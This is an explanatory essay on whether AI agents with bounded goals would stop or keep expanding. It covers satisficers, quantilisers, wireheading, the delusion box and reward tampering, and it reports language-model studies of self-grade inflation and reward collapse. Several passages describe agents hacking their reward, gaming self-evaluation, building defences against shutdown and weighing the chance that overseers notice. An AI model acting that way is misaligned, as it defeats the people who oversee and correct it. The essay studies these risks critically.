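Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a similar argument in his talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. His example is the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron in Disney's *Fantasia*. Suppose the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and gets nothing for extra water. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will still use any spare resources to raise that probability, in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim.

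Soares also warns that a system with a limited overall goal may contain processes with open-ended goals, such as making the best possible use of the system's memory. Such a process could keep improving the system after the main task is done.

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think an AI with complicated goals would probably have at least one that it could never fully satisfy, and would use all its remaining resources on that one. People, for example, want only so much oxygen, but many would keep making the world better for as long as this took little effort or money, so their preferences as a whole have no limit. If each goal independently had a 90% chance of being bounded, an agent with twenty goals would have only a 12% chance of being fully satisfiable.

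Real goals may not be independent, since a training method that produced one bounded goal might well produce others. An agent's bounded goals could also restrict how it pursued an open-ended one. If it wanted to compute more digits of pi and also to preserve a particular forest, it wouldn't clear that forest to make room for computers, but it could build them nearly everywhere else.

A 2026 forum post, *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, suggests that if an AI has a bounded goal that is cheap to satisfy, developers could promise to satisfy it for as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. The AI would then have little to gain by taking over. If it were 95% sure that the developers would keep their promise, it would need to be more than about 95% sure that a takeover would succeed before it had reason to try. It would have equally little reason to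 risk what it had on a dangerous upgrade.

The proposal could backfire if the AI also had more ambitious goals. In the post's example, 90% of an AI's motives take little to satisfy and 10% are ambitious. Once developers have satisfied the first group, the AI has mainly its ambitions left to pursue, although it still has a strong reason to avoid being caught. According to the post, the method is unlikely to work indefinitely on an AI that becomes vastly more powerful than humanity.

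### Would a satisficer stay one?

Designers might try to avoid endless checking by building an agent that doesn't maximise. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits Herbert Simon with suggesting in 1956 that agents could "satisfice", or accept any outcome that is good enough.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Armstrong describes a satisficer that wants paperclips and is content with an expected total of 9. Once it is 90% sure of having made ten, it has reached its target (0.9 × 10 = 9) and has no need to count them again. But he argues that if it can modify itself, it may turn itself into a maximiser before it gets that far:

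1. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected number of paperclips, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't.
2. So if the satisficer has a plan that would reach its target, a maximiser in its place could expect to do at least as well.
3. The plan may be complicated, while rewriting itself may be simple.
4. The easiest way for the satisficer to reach its target may therefore be to become a maximiser and leave the planning to its new self.

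Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents would penalise it for being a maximiser.

One reader of the post gave an example in which a satisficer has to change to reach its target. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips, is invited onto a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she turns those down. She knows she would accept the 9, so her expected total of (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5 is too low. A maximiser would hold out for 10 and expect (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

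But Sally could also reach her target by deciding in advance to turn down the first prize, without becoming a maximiser in everything else she does. Armstrong accepts that a satisficer wouldn't need to rewrite itself if it chose whole strategies in advance, though he thinks it would often behave like a maximiser anyway.

Another objection is that a satisficer that has already reached its target has no reason to change. Armstrong shows that becoming a maximiser can be good enough, but not that the agent would prefer it to the other acceptable options. The definition of satisficing doesn't specify how to choose among them. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers find a very reliable way to stop them from becoming maximisers. This seems too strong, since a satisficer that always chose the acceptable option using the fewest resources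 might often leave itself unchanged.

An agent whose goal can be satisfied might still build another agent that doesn't stop. Benson-Tilsen and Soares remark that creating a powerful sub-agent is "a surefire way to satisfice". The sub-agent could continue to improve itself long after the original agent's goal was satisfied.

A different kind of satisficer gives no value to paperclips beyond the ninth. If it could either make nine for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of making ten million, it would find the gamble almost worthless. Armstrong's satisficer would find the gamble acceptable, because its expected total is 10 paperclips. This agent would also not want to become a maximiser of the uncapped total, because that maximiser would take the gamble. But the capped agent already maximises a bounded utility function, so, like the 32-paperclip agent, it may keep checking that it really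 has nine.

### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design called the quantiliser, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. It starts with a range of ordinary actions, perhaps weighted by how likely a person would be to take them. It then ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction, such as the top 10%.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 equally likely actions, and the one with the highest expected utility is to start improving itself without limit. A maximiser would certainly choose that action. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 10% has 100 actions to choose from, so it has a 1% chance of choosing it. If it picks from the top 1%, the chance rises to 10%. A quantiliser that considers only the best action is a maximiser.

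A quantiliser that picks from the top 10% of ordinary actions is at most ten times as likely to take any given action as it would be if it picked from all of them. Taylor uses this to show that the expected harm from relying on the quantiliser is at most ten times that from relying on the ordinary actions. For the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. Turning into a maximiser may be an excellent way to satisfice, but a quantiliser will rarely do it if it is rare among the ordinary actions.

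A quantiliser can still rank an upgrade highly for its usefulness, but usefulness alone can't make the upgrade a near-certain choice. Whether it upgrades itself depends heavily on which actions its designers count as ordinary. Redesigning an AI is very unusual for office clerks but routine for AI engineers, so a quantiliser whose baseline is the behaviour of AI engineers may well upgrade itself often.

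Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers also perform badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Small risks can add up. A quantiliser with a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting runaway self-improvement each time it acts has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 actions.

### Do language models stop when they have enough?

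A forum question from February 2026, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals*, rejects endless checking as unrealistic, because current models seem to satisfice and don't appear to reason about minimising uncertainty. It also argues that an agent has no incentive to keep pursuing a subgoal once it has achieved the goal the subgoal served. One commenter suggested that models stop mainly because they can't yet work well over long periods, and that a more capable model with the same values would maximise. The behaviour of present models can't rule this out, but it does show that a system can be useful without trying to be as certain as possible.

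*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would respect a limit built into their task. In one test, a model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The model earned one point for each unit it added, but lost ten points for every unit of distance from the target whenever the quantity was more than ten units away. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps.

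Both models mostly succeeded when they had to manage a single quantity. With two, they often did well at first and then pushed one quantity far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini had a target of 100 for each quantity and finished with one 10,978 above its target.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes, including that the models fell back on maximising, or that they copied the pattern of their own recent actions. Copying seems more likely in the run with GPT-4o mini, because an agent trying to score points would have stopped. The model added 15 units, then 20, then 25, and eventually 325, when the penalty was more than 300 times the reward for adding them. The experiment shows that a system can understand a limit and still fail to keep to it, but it is weak evidence that these models were maximising.

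### Guarding a small region

A goal can also be limited to one place. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet could still use matter from the rest of the universe to build computers and ever stronger defences. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants only to paint a particular car red. After painting it, the AI could build defences so that nobody could ever paint the car blue.

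Protecting the clips can be a stronger motive than checking them, because the danger never goes away. Suppose the 32-paperclip agent values every century that its clips survive. If they have a 1% chance of being destroyed each century, they will last about 100 centuries on average. Reducing the risk to 0.1% raises the average to 1,000 centuries, and reducing it to 0.01% raises it to 10,000. Each tenfold reduction in risk gains ten times as much as the one before, whereas each check in the earlier example gained a tenth as much. The goal therefore has no upper limit, even though the number of clips does. The agent would also have a reason to improve its mind, since it might have to anticipate attackers it had never met.

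Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalize the argument about resources. They divide a model universe into regions and add up how much the agent values the final state of each. Resources from one region can let the agent do more in another. They prove that an agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about if doing so yields at least as many resources as it uses and lets the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. If it cares about the region a little, it will still take them when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

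A bounded goal may not meet the condition that more resources lead to a better result. The agent in this model knows exactly what its actions will do, so if it can already achieve its goal in full, more resources can't help. It might still take them, since a plan that includes taking them can be just as good, but it doesn't have to. Bostrom's agents have a reason to take more because they are never certain of success or safety.

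Bostrom accepts that an agent may have no reason to expand if it has no easy way to collect resources, or if others have already claimed them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can represent increases in intelligence only crudely, so the model supports predictions about gathering resources better than predictions about self-improvement.

### What to look for in a goal

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible with limited effort, in a limited time and within a bounded part of space. One can judge whether an agent with such a goal would settle by checking whether the goal has a maximum value, a significant penalty for acting and an end date.

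The ceiling has to apply to everything the agent values, including how long a result lasts. A ceiling can also be very high. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI might be satisfied only when it had a whole galaxy. *Task AGI* notes that an AI built for limited tasks needs only enough power to do them. But such an AI might still improve itself, since a difficult task could require a great deal of self-improvement.

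The penalty for each action has to matter to the agent itself. If success is worth at most 1 and every action subtracts 0.0005, the agent will never plan to take more than 2,000 actions, because the total penalty would exceed the value of success. The designers also have to make the penalty hard to avoid. If they penalise only the electricity the agent uses itself, it can build a helper with its own power supply, much as Omohundro expects an AI to get around a ban on editing its own code.

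If a goal has an end date, the agent has no reason to guard the result forever. An agent that wants 32 good paperclips to exist at noon on Friday has no reason to protect them on Saturday, and as noon approaches it has less time to benefit from an upgrade. But after noon it is indifferent to everything, including whether it stops. If it has left factories running or a successor under construction, it has no reason to shut them down. The designers would have to give it a reason, for example by making its score at noon depend on whether it had already arranged for itself, the factories and any successor to stop.

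## Can the agent satisfy its goal by changing its own signals?

An agent that has achieved a bounded goal may still have work to do, because something could undo the result. It might avoid that work by wireheading, which means altering the signal it uses to judge how well it is doing.

The word comes from the rat experiments that Omohundro mentions, which James Olds and Peter Milner began in the 1950s. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* recounts that the rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, and that they died early. Yampolskiy sees the same pattern in counterfeiters, who obtain money without producing the goods or services whose value money is supposed to measure.

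Whether wireheading would satisfy an agent depends on whether it wants the signal or what the signal measures. A counterfeiter who wants money gets it by printing banknotes, but someone who wanted people to have more goods would gain nothing by printing them.

### Wanting the signal or wanting what it measures

The reward maximiser, modelled on Omohundro's chess robot, can raise its win counter directly without playing chess. Omohundro says this problem disappears if the utility function describes what the designers want to happen in the world, in this case winning games.

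Suppose two agents each expect to make 100 paperclips today, and someone offers them a device that would set their clip counters to a million but stop them from making any clips. An agent that wants a high reading accepts, while one that wants paperclips refuses because it would make none instead of 100. The second agent knows that the device would later make it believe it had a million clips, but it judges the offer by what it expects now, before the device has changed its beliefs.

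The second agent also has a reason to protect its counter. If a fault made the counter show a million, the agent might stop work too early or make bad plans. Omohundro therefore expects almost all self-improving systems to protect both their utility functions and the way they measure utility against corruption. This argument applies to agents that value something in the world, but the reward maximiser would protect its register only from changes that lowered the number.

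Even the agent that wants paperclips could mistake the device for a better clip-making machine and accept it. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that agents should value states of a modelled world instead of their inputs, and he accepts that the model has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he argues that an agent with an inaccurate model would have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. A superintelligence would be less likely to make either mistake because it is very good at prediction.

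### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which agents would deceive themselves if they could. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world, which the agent can program to change anything it observes. They considered four agents, all based on AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent that no computer could run.

| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
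|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | As much reward as possible | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal, as soon as possible | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation correctly | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible | Avoids using it consistently |

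None of the agents knows at first that the box exists. Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent believes with probability p that the box exists and, if it does, expects an average reward of r without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box has an expected reward of at least p. Not using it has an expected reward of at most pr + (1 − p), since the reward is at most 1 if the box doesn't exist. The agent will therefore use the box once p is greater than 1 / (2 − r), if not sooner. That threshold is about 67% if r is 0.5, and about 91% if r is 0.9.

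The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If it could fake success in 3 steps but would take 10 to achieve it, faking it is worth 128 (2⁷) times as much. The agent will therefore try the box even if the box has only slightly more than a 1 in 128 chance of existing. But Ring and Orseau define this agent's goal entirely by what it observes. An agent that wanted paperclips to exist would refuse the box, just as it refused the device, so their result doesn't show that every agent with a goal would fake success.

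The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it can't learn anything about the outside world from its own program. Ring and Orseau conclude that this type of agent may be the most suitable for general AI. That seems to go well beyond their result that it wouldn't deceive itself, since they don't examine what else it might do to obtain knowledge.

They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. In a simplified case, the ideal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only purpose is to survive. Only a change to its code can reduce its reward, because it can otherwise give itself the maximum. It also stays alert, because it replaces only its reward signal and still observes everything else.

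The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because replacing everything it observes with a sequence it can predict makes it blind to danger. To live longer, it would have to look at the world and make prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent might look for a safe state before using the box, for example by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Ring and Orseau present these conclusions as "statements" supported by "arguments", and give proofs only where they can.

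### Changing the goal instead of the signal

An agent that can modify itself could also leave its signals alone and choose an easier goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it submits the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

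- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but doesn't take into account that changing itself would change how it acts.
- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and does take this into account.

Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 per turn from playing chess, and gives each turn 0.9 times as much weight as the one before. Playing is then worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. The hedonistic agent values the new utility function at 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so it submits the command. The realistic agent refuses, because it counts the chess reward it would earn afterwards. Its future self would have no reason to win and might average only 0.1 per turn, for a total of 1. The ignorant agent expects 5 either way, because it assumes it will go on playing as before, so it might submit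 the command and damage itself by accident.

Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a hedonistic agent, rewriting its goal so that everything counts as success is always an optimal choice, while an ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes. They also prove that if a realistic agent starts out making the best choices by its original utility function, every later version that it actually becomes will also make the best choices by that function. Hibbard had proved a related result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but only for an agent that requires a strict expected gain before modifying itself. The newer theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

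The theorem allows self-improvement, since a realistic agent can still accept a change that makes it faster if it continues to serve the original goal. The theorem also allows wireheading. The chess agent's original utility function refers to the reward it receives, so a realistic version would refuse to change the function but might still alter the chess program to report wins that never happened. To reject both changes, an agent has to judge them by its present goal, and that goal has to be about the world.

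### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach suggested that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of *The Big Lebowski*. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes Bach's post as tongue-in-cheek and points to an earlier version of the idea in Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), where a smart machine first considers whether it is easier to perform a task or to get out of it.

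Bach's remark is not a theorem in the mathematical sense, because it has no proof. As an argument, it needs roughly these steps:

1. The agent wants the output of its reward function, and doesn't care about what the function is supposed to measure.
2. It is able to hack the function, and this is easier than the task.
3. It prefers the easier way of getting its reward.
4. It therefore hacks the function, and after that it has nothing left to do.

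The first step fails for an agent that wants paperclips. *The Lebowski Theorem*, a forum post that sets out both sides, gives two replies a defender could make. First, an agent rewarded for a proxy has no obvious reason to care about the "real" goal. Second, it would be strange if developers found it very hard to give an AI safeguards but very easy to give it a robust idea of what winning at chess means.

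The second reply leaves out goals that nobody intended. One commenter on the post expects training to produce a goal that merely correlates with reward, so that the AI might fill the universe with chessboards covered in microscopic pieces. This wouldn't be what its developers meant by chess, but the goal would still be about the world, so the AI couldn't get more chessboards by changing a counter.

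The first reply assumes that an agent trained with rewards will want reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but an agent could learn that behaviour because it came to value the reward, the task, or something else that accompanied both. The Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* also raises the question of whether such systems aim for reward. The answer may differ between systems.

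The third step has a different weakness. Another commenter asks whether "bother" and "harder" assume a lazy AI. As with the 32-paperclip agent's checks, effort matters only if it could set back the agent's goal. If an easy hack would keep the signal at its maximum for a year and a difficult one for a million years, an agent that cares about all those years has reason to choose the difficult one. People also often pursue goals that are much harder than getting drugs.

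If an agent that wanted only reward hacked its reward while people could still switch it off, they would probably shut it down within days and try a different design. So the agents that became superintelligent would more often be ones that didn't want to hack their reward, or that waited until nobody could stop them.

An agent really could settle by taking a shortcut, as in the Lebowski argument, and the shortcut needn't involve a signal. One commenter imagines a paperclip maximiser that stops because it concludes that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips. It would stop only if its utility function counted every paperclip in existence. If the function counted only the paperclips that existed because of the agent, the agent would still have a reason to make more.

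### Would a wireheaded agent be quiet?

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the late 1970s, came close to being an idle addict. It could change its own rules and goals to make interesting discoveries. According to Yampolskiy, Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it inactive the next morning. It had changed its rules to value making no errors as highly as making productive discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Lenat fixed this by keeping the code for its reward separate from the code it could modify, though a more capable program might have planned for his return.

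Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced reward maximiser would be very active. Cohen and Hutter's article in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. The agent sees the number through a camera and tries to maximise it.

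1. The agent's past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number its camera saw, so it can't tell which of them determines its reward.
2. If it can test this without risking much reward, it does so, for example by holding a piece of paper with a different number on it in front of the camera.
3. Its reward matches the number on the paper, so it learns that what matters is what the camera sees.
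4. It arranges for the camera to see a 1, and then tries to make sure that nothing ever changes this.

The last step never ends, because the agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. The agent would therefore compete with humans for all the usable energy on Earth. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had earlier reviewed arguments that agents like AIXI would seek arbitrary power to control their own reward.

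This agent, like the 32-paperclip agent guarding its clips, can always gain by making its success last longer. How much it would risk for more time depends on its patience. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for every day its signal stays at the maximum, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that people will switch it off for good. It could build defences that would remove this danger, but there is a 5% chance that people would notice the attempt and switch it off immediately. The table shows the total discounted reward it can expect.

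| Agent | Leave things as they are | Build defences |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient (discounts by 10% a day) | 9.91 | 9.5 |
| Patient (discounts by 0.01% a day) | 909 | 9,500 |

The impatient agent does nothing, while the patient one builds the defences. If people had no chance of noticing, both agents would build them, because neither would have to give up any reward. The patient agent would also benefit from a better mind, but the benefit would shrink as the remaining danger approached zero.

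The agent would refuse to edit its own estimate of the danger just to stop worrying, for the same reason that the paperclip agent refused the device. It would judge the edit by its current estimate, under which an agent that ignored threats would be more likely to lose its signal.

If the signal has no maximum, the agent has a further reason to expand. Each bit of memory it adds to the register that stores the signal doubles the largest number the register can hold. Yampolskiy describes the extreme case, in which a machine turns the universe's matter into memory to store an ever larger number.

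Some wireheaded agents would be passive. Everitt and colleagues note that a hedonistic agent might care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function, or might not care whether anyone shut it down. They don't say when each would happen. If the new function assigns maximum utility to every possible future, including those in which the agent no longer exists, the agent has no reason to defend itself.

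The argument of Cohen and his co-authors also depends on the agent planning over the long term, taking seriously the possibility that its reward comes from the camera, and being able to defeat the people who try to stop it. A designer could try to avoid these conditions, and Cohen and Hutter ask researchers to look for advanced designs that violate their assumptions. *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, examines when an agent would have a reason to interfere with its reward process, which can help designers remove that reason.

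### Noisy televisions and dark rooms

An agent can become preoccupied without tampering with its own signals. Some designers encourage programs to explore by rewarding them for prediction errors, so that a program seeks out places it can't yet predict. But a television showing random static is always unpredictable, so the program may stop in front of it and explore no further. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

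Suppose the agent is rewarded for its prediction error. Its error in a new room is 1 on the first visit and halves with each return, while its error on television static is always 0.8. A second visit to the room would earn only 0.5, so the agent prefers the television. If the designer instead rewards it for reducing its errors, the second visit earns 0.5 (the fall from 1 to 0.5) and the static earns nothing, because the agent never gets better at predicting it. The agent then leaves the television and continues exploring.

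A better mind may find a pattern in what looks like static, just as an encrypted message looks random but has a pattern. An agent that wanted to reduce its errors could therefore benefit from improving itself, whereas one that simply wanted errors already gets an endless supply from the static. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent may also get stuck watching the television. It assumes that a deterministic program produces its observations and chooses actions that make them as hard to predict as possible, so it could keep treating pure noise as information.

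The opposite problem concerns agents that try to avoid surprise. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that brains work to minimise surprise, and critics asked why animals don't then find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston and other defenders of the theory reply that surprise depends on what a creature expects. An animal expects to be fed and warm and to move around, so growing hungrier in a dark room would surprise it more and more, and it would leave to find food.

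The reply explains why animals don't stay in dark rooms, but it relies on the expectations they already have. A machine that needed no food and expected only darkness would have no reason to leave. If it also expected to go on existing, it would have the same dilemma as the prediction-seeking agent, because watching for threats to its room would risk surprise. So to predict what a surprise-minimising superintelligence would do, we would have to know which expectations its designers or its training had given it.

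### Do language models inflate their own grades?

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the output of language models, sometimes including the judge's own. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models grade one another's conversations and their own, and corrected for how good each model was and how generous each judge was. Every model favoured itself, by an average of 2.6 points. The bias ranged from 0.5 to 12.9 points, and was largest in the weakest model.

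In *ComplexIF* (2026), the model GPT-OSS 120B seems to have pushed all the scores towards the middle rather than favoured itself. It gave itself 2.8 points more than the average of two other judges, but it also gave 3.9 and 3.0 extra points to two unrelated weak models and marked down the strongest ones.

In these tests, the grades had no effect on the models. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, made the grade the reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run had 500 rounds and one of three conditions:

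- In the control condition, an outside measure of accuracy determined the reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade didn't affect its reward.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was its reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries and the grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 in the control condition, where the grade wasn't the reward. Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it wasn't, so more than half of the inflation occurred without any incentive. Part of that may come from the accuracy measure, which compares a summary's wording with a reference text and can give a reasonable summary a low score. The difference of 0.37 between the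 conditions is better evidence of wireheading, because both used the same self-grading prompt.

Inflation was much lower, at about 0.20, for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to cheat without abandoning the task.

The training method makes any output that earns a high reward more likely, so it would favour high grades even in a model that neither wanted reward nor knew where it came from. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce wireheading behaviour, but not that the models planned it. The models also had no chance to protect their reward from interruption. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist inflating their grades or do it more subtly, and that a model that understood its situation could inflate them to influence whether people deployed it.

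Other researchers have rewarded models for giving consistent answers. A model answers the same problem several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. This can improve reasoning at first, but *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that with longer training, the reward suddenly rose while accuracy on new problems collapsed. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question, so its answers always agreed.

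How the training fails depends on the signal. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared five such rewards on one small model and found that all eventually failed. One reward multiplied the probabilities of all the words in an answer. Every extra word lowers that product, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Averaging over the words encouraged it to pad its answers with repetitive text. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade.

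Collapse also depends on the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a general 1.5-billion-parameter model collapsed on science questions whether the researchers rewarded it for agreement or for confidence. A mathematics-specialised version of the same size remained stable on mathematics problems when rewarded for agreement, but collapsed after about 200 steps when rewarded for confidence.

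*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for some of these differences. Training on one problem also changes how a model answers others, so a small shift towards one answer can spread and reinforce itself. In Ding's simulations, models that were confident at the start didn't collapse. In a small language model, removing the direction of change shared across problems prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also examines what the errors in a batch of problems have in common. On this account, errors are dangerous when they all push the model the same way, but it can learn from many wrong votes if they push it in different directions.

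## Could thinking itself be the goal?

Preoccupation with a reward signal looks like a malfunction, but some philosophers have held that contemplation is what the highest minds do. The orthogonality thesis already allows for a contemplative superintelligence, so arguments for one have to show more than that it is possible. Some writers argue that contemplation is the best activity, some that advanced minds will probably turn inward, and some that developers should build minds on contemplative principles.

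### Is contemplation the best activity?

In the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the happiest life is one of contemplation. Contemplation exercises the intellect, which he considers the best part of us, on the best things we can know. We can keep it up longer than any other activity, and it is pleasant and requires little beyond the necessities of life. We also do it for its own sake, since it produces nothing further, whereas soldiers fight for peace and statesmen seek power and honours.

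Aristotle also argues by elimination. Everyone supposes that the gods are happy and active, yet they would look absurd making contracts or returning deposits, and they can't show self-control because they have no bad appetites. Once we rule out action and production, only contemplation is left for them.

In *Metaphysics XII*, Aristotle asks what a perfect mind would think about. His answer runs roughly as follows:

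1. A mind that thought about nothing would be no better than someone asleep.
2. Some things are not worth thinking about, so a perfect mind thinks about the best thing there is.
3. If the best thing were something else, that thing would be more precious than the mind.
4. The mind therefore thinks about itself, and "its thinking is a thinking on thinking".
5. It never changes, because any change would be for the worse.

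The last step rules out self-improvement only for a mind that could not be better. Aristotle's God is eternal and has no matter, size or parts. A superintelligence would run on physical hardware and could still make mistakes, so some changes would improve it. Aristotle says that a human philosopher can contemplate truth "the better the wiser he is", which gives an imperfect thinker a reason to become wiser.

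Aristotle claims that contemplation is desirable for people and that a perfect mind could do nothing else. To predict from this that a superintelligence would contemplate, one would have to show that it would want to do whatever activity is best. A paperclip maximiser could accept Aristotle's reasoning and still make paperclips, just as it could understand morality without being motivated by it.

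The argument from pleasure also generalises from humans, though Aristotle himself says that each kind of animal has its own proper pleasure, and quotes Heraclitus's remark that donkeys would prefer sweepings to gold. Whatever an artificial agent has in place of pleasure might likewise have nothing to do with contemplation. The argument by elimination applies only to beings that lack nothing, whereas an agent with an open-ended goal always has something left to do.

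### Would advanced minds turn inward?

The futurist John Smart proposes in *The transcension hypothesis* (2012) that all sufficiently advanced civilisations move into "inner space", meaning ever smaller, denser and more efficient forms of computation. They would end up in something like a black hole, which he suggests may be ideal for computing and learning. If so, this might help explain why we have found no sign of other civilisations. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021), he puts the hypothesis more cautiously, writing that advanced intelligence "may be" fated to go this way.

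Smart compares the process to the growth of an embryo. Most of what happens in evolution is unpredictable, but development reliably produces certain results, which is why identical twins look alike. He thinks the universe also develops, and that a civilisation that stayed in ordinary space would be a rare developmental failure.

The comparison between civilisations and twins lacks a well-supported mechanism. Twins develop alike because they share genes, which natural selection has shaped over many generations, whereas civilisations on different planets have no shared inheritance of this kind. Smart mentions the idea that black holes might replicate universes, which could in principle allow selection among universes, but nobody has observed a universe reproducing.

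Nobody has observed a civilisation turning inward, but Smart makes two predictions that could be tested. Each civilisation's radio and television signals should reliably cease as it makes the transition, and planets with signs of life should be scarcer in an inner ring of the galaxy, where older civilisations would already have turned inward. So far, the main evidence is that we have detected no signals, which we would also expect if there were no other civilisations.

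The inward turn could explain the silence only if it were almost universal. Suppose 1,000 civilisations have reached the necessary level, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of turning inward. The chance that all of them do so is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If each has only a 99% chance, it falls to about 1 in 23,000. However, we might not notice those that didn't turn inward.

An agent that wanted to think quickly would have a reason to keep its mind small. Light takes about 40 milliseconds to travel a distance equal to the Earth's diameter but only about 3 nanoseconds to travel a metre, so the parts of a compact computer can exchange information much faster than those of a computer spread over a planet. The agent might still need a lot of matter and energy to run that mind, and could gather them from far away.

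The web developer Maciej Cegłowski reaches a similar doubt about ambitious machines from the behaviour of clever people. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his site Idle Words, he makes several claims of different strength:

- Complex minds are *likely* to have complex motives, and this may be part of what intelligence is. A paperclip maximiser would very likely spend its time writing poems about paperclips or arguing about them online.
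- It is *perfectly possible* that an AI would do very little. The smartest person Cegłowski ever met was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft.
- *Maybe* any mind much smarter than ours would be crippled by despair, or spend all its time in "Buddha-like contemplation". We can't define intelligence well enough to know whether more of it comes at a price.

Only the last of these concerns contemplation, and Cegłowski offers it as something we can't exclude.

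MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) accepts that a highly intelligent system probably needs a complex understanding of the world, but denies that its goals must be complex. A corporation can have thousands of employees and elaborate plans, all directed at maximising its net present value. An agent that chooses between writing poetry and building a factory by the expected number of paperclips will build the factory, however good the case for poetry is on other grounds. It would write poems if they persuaded people to make more paperclips than the factory would.

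The reply shows that a complex mind can have a simple goal, which is enough to support the orthogonality thesis. It doesn't show that minds produced by training will usually have simple goals. Even if Cegłowski is right about complex motives, they needn't lead to contemplation, because an agent with many goals is more likely to have one it can never finish.

MIRI takes the roommate as evidence that people aren't maximisers, and that designers might therefore be able to build AI systems with limited ambitions. It doubts this would happen by default, because companies can profit from systems that solve more problems and have no such reason to perfect one that only plays World of Warcraft. It also argues that maximisation is easier to specify than laziness. The profit argument seems stronger, because developers who rely on training don't specify all of a system's goals, but they do choose which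 systems to sell.

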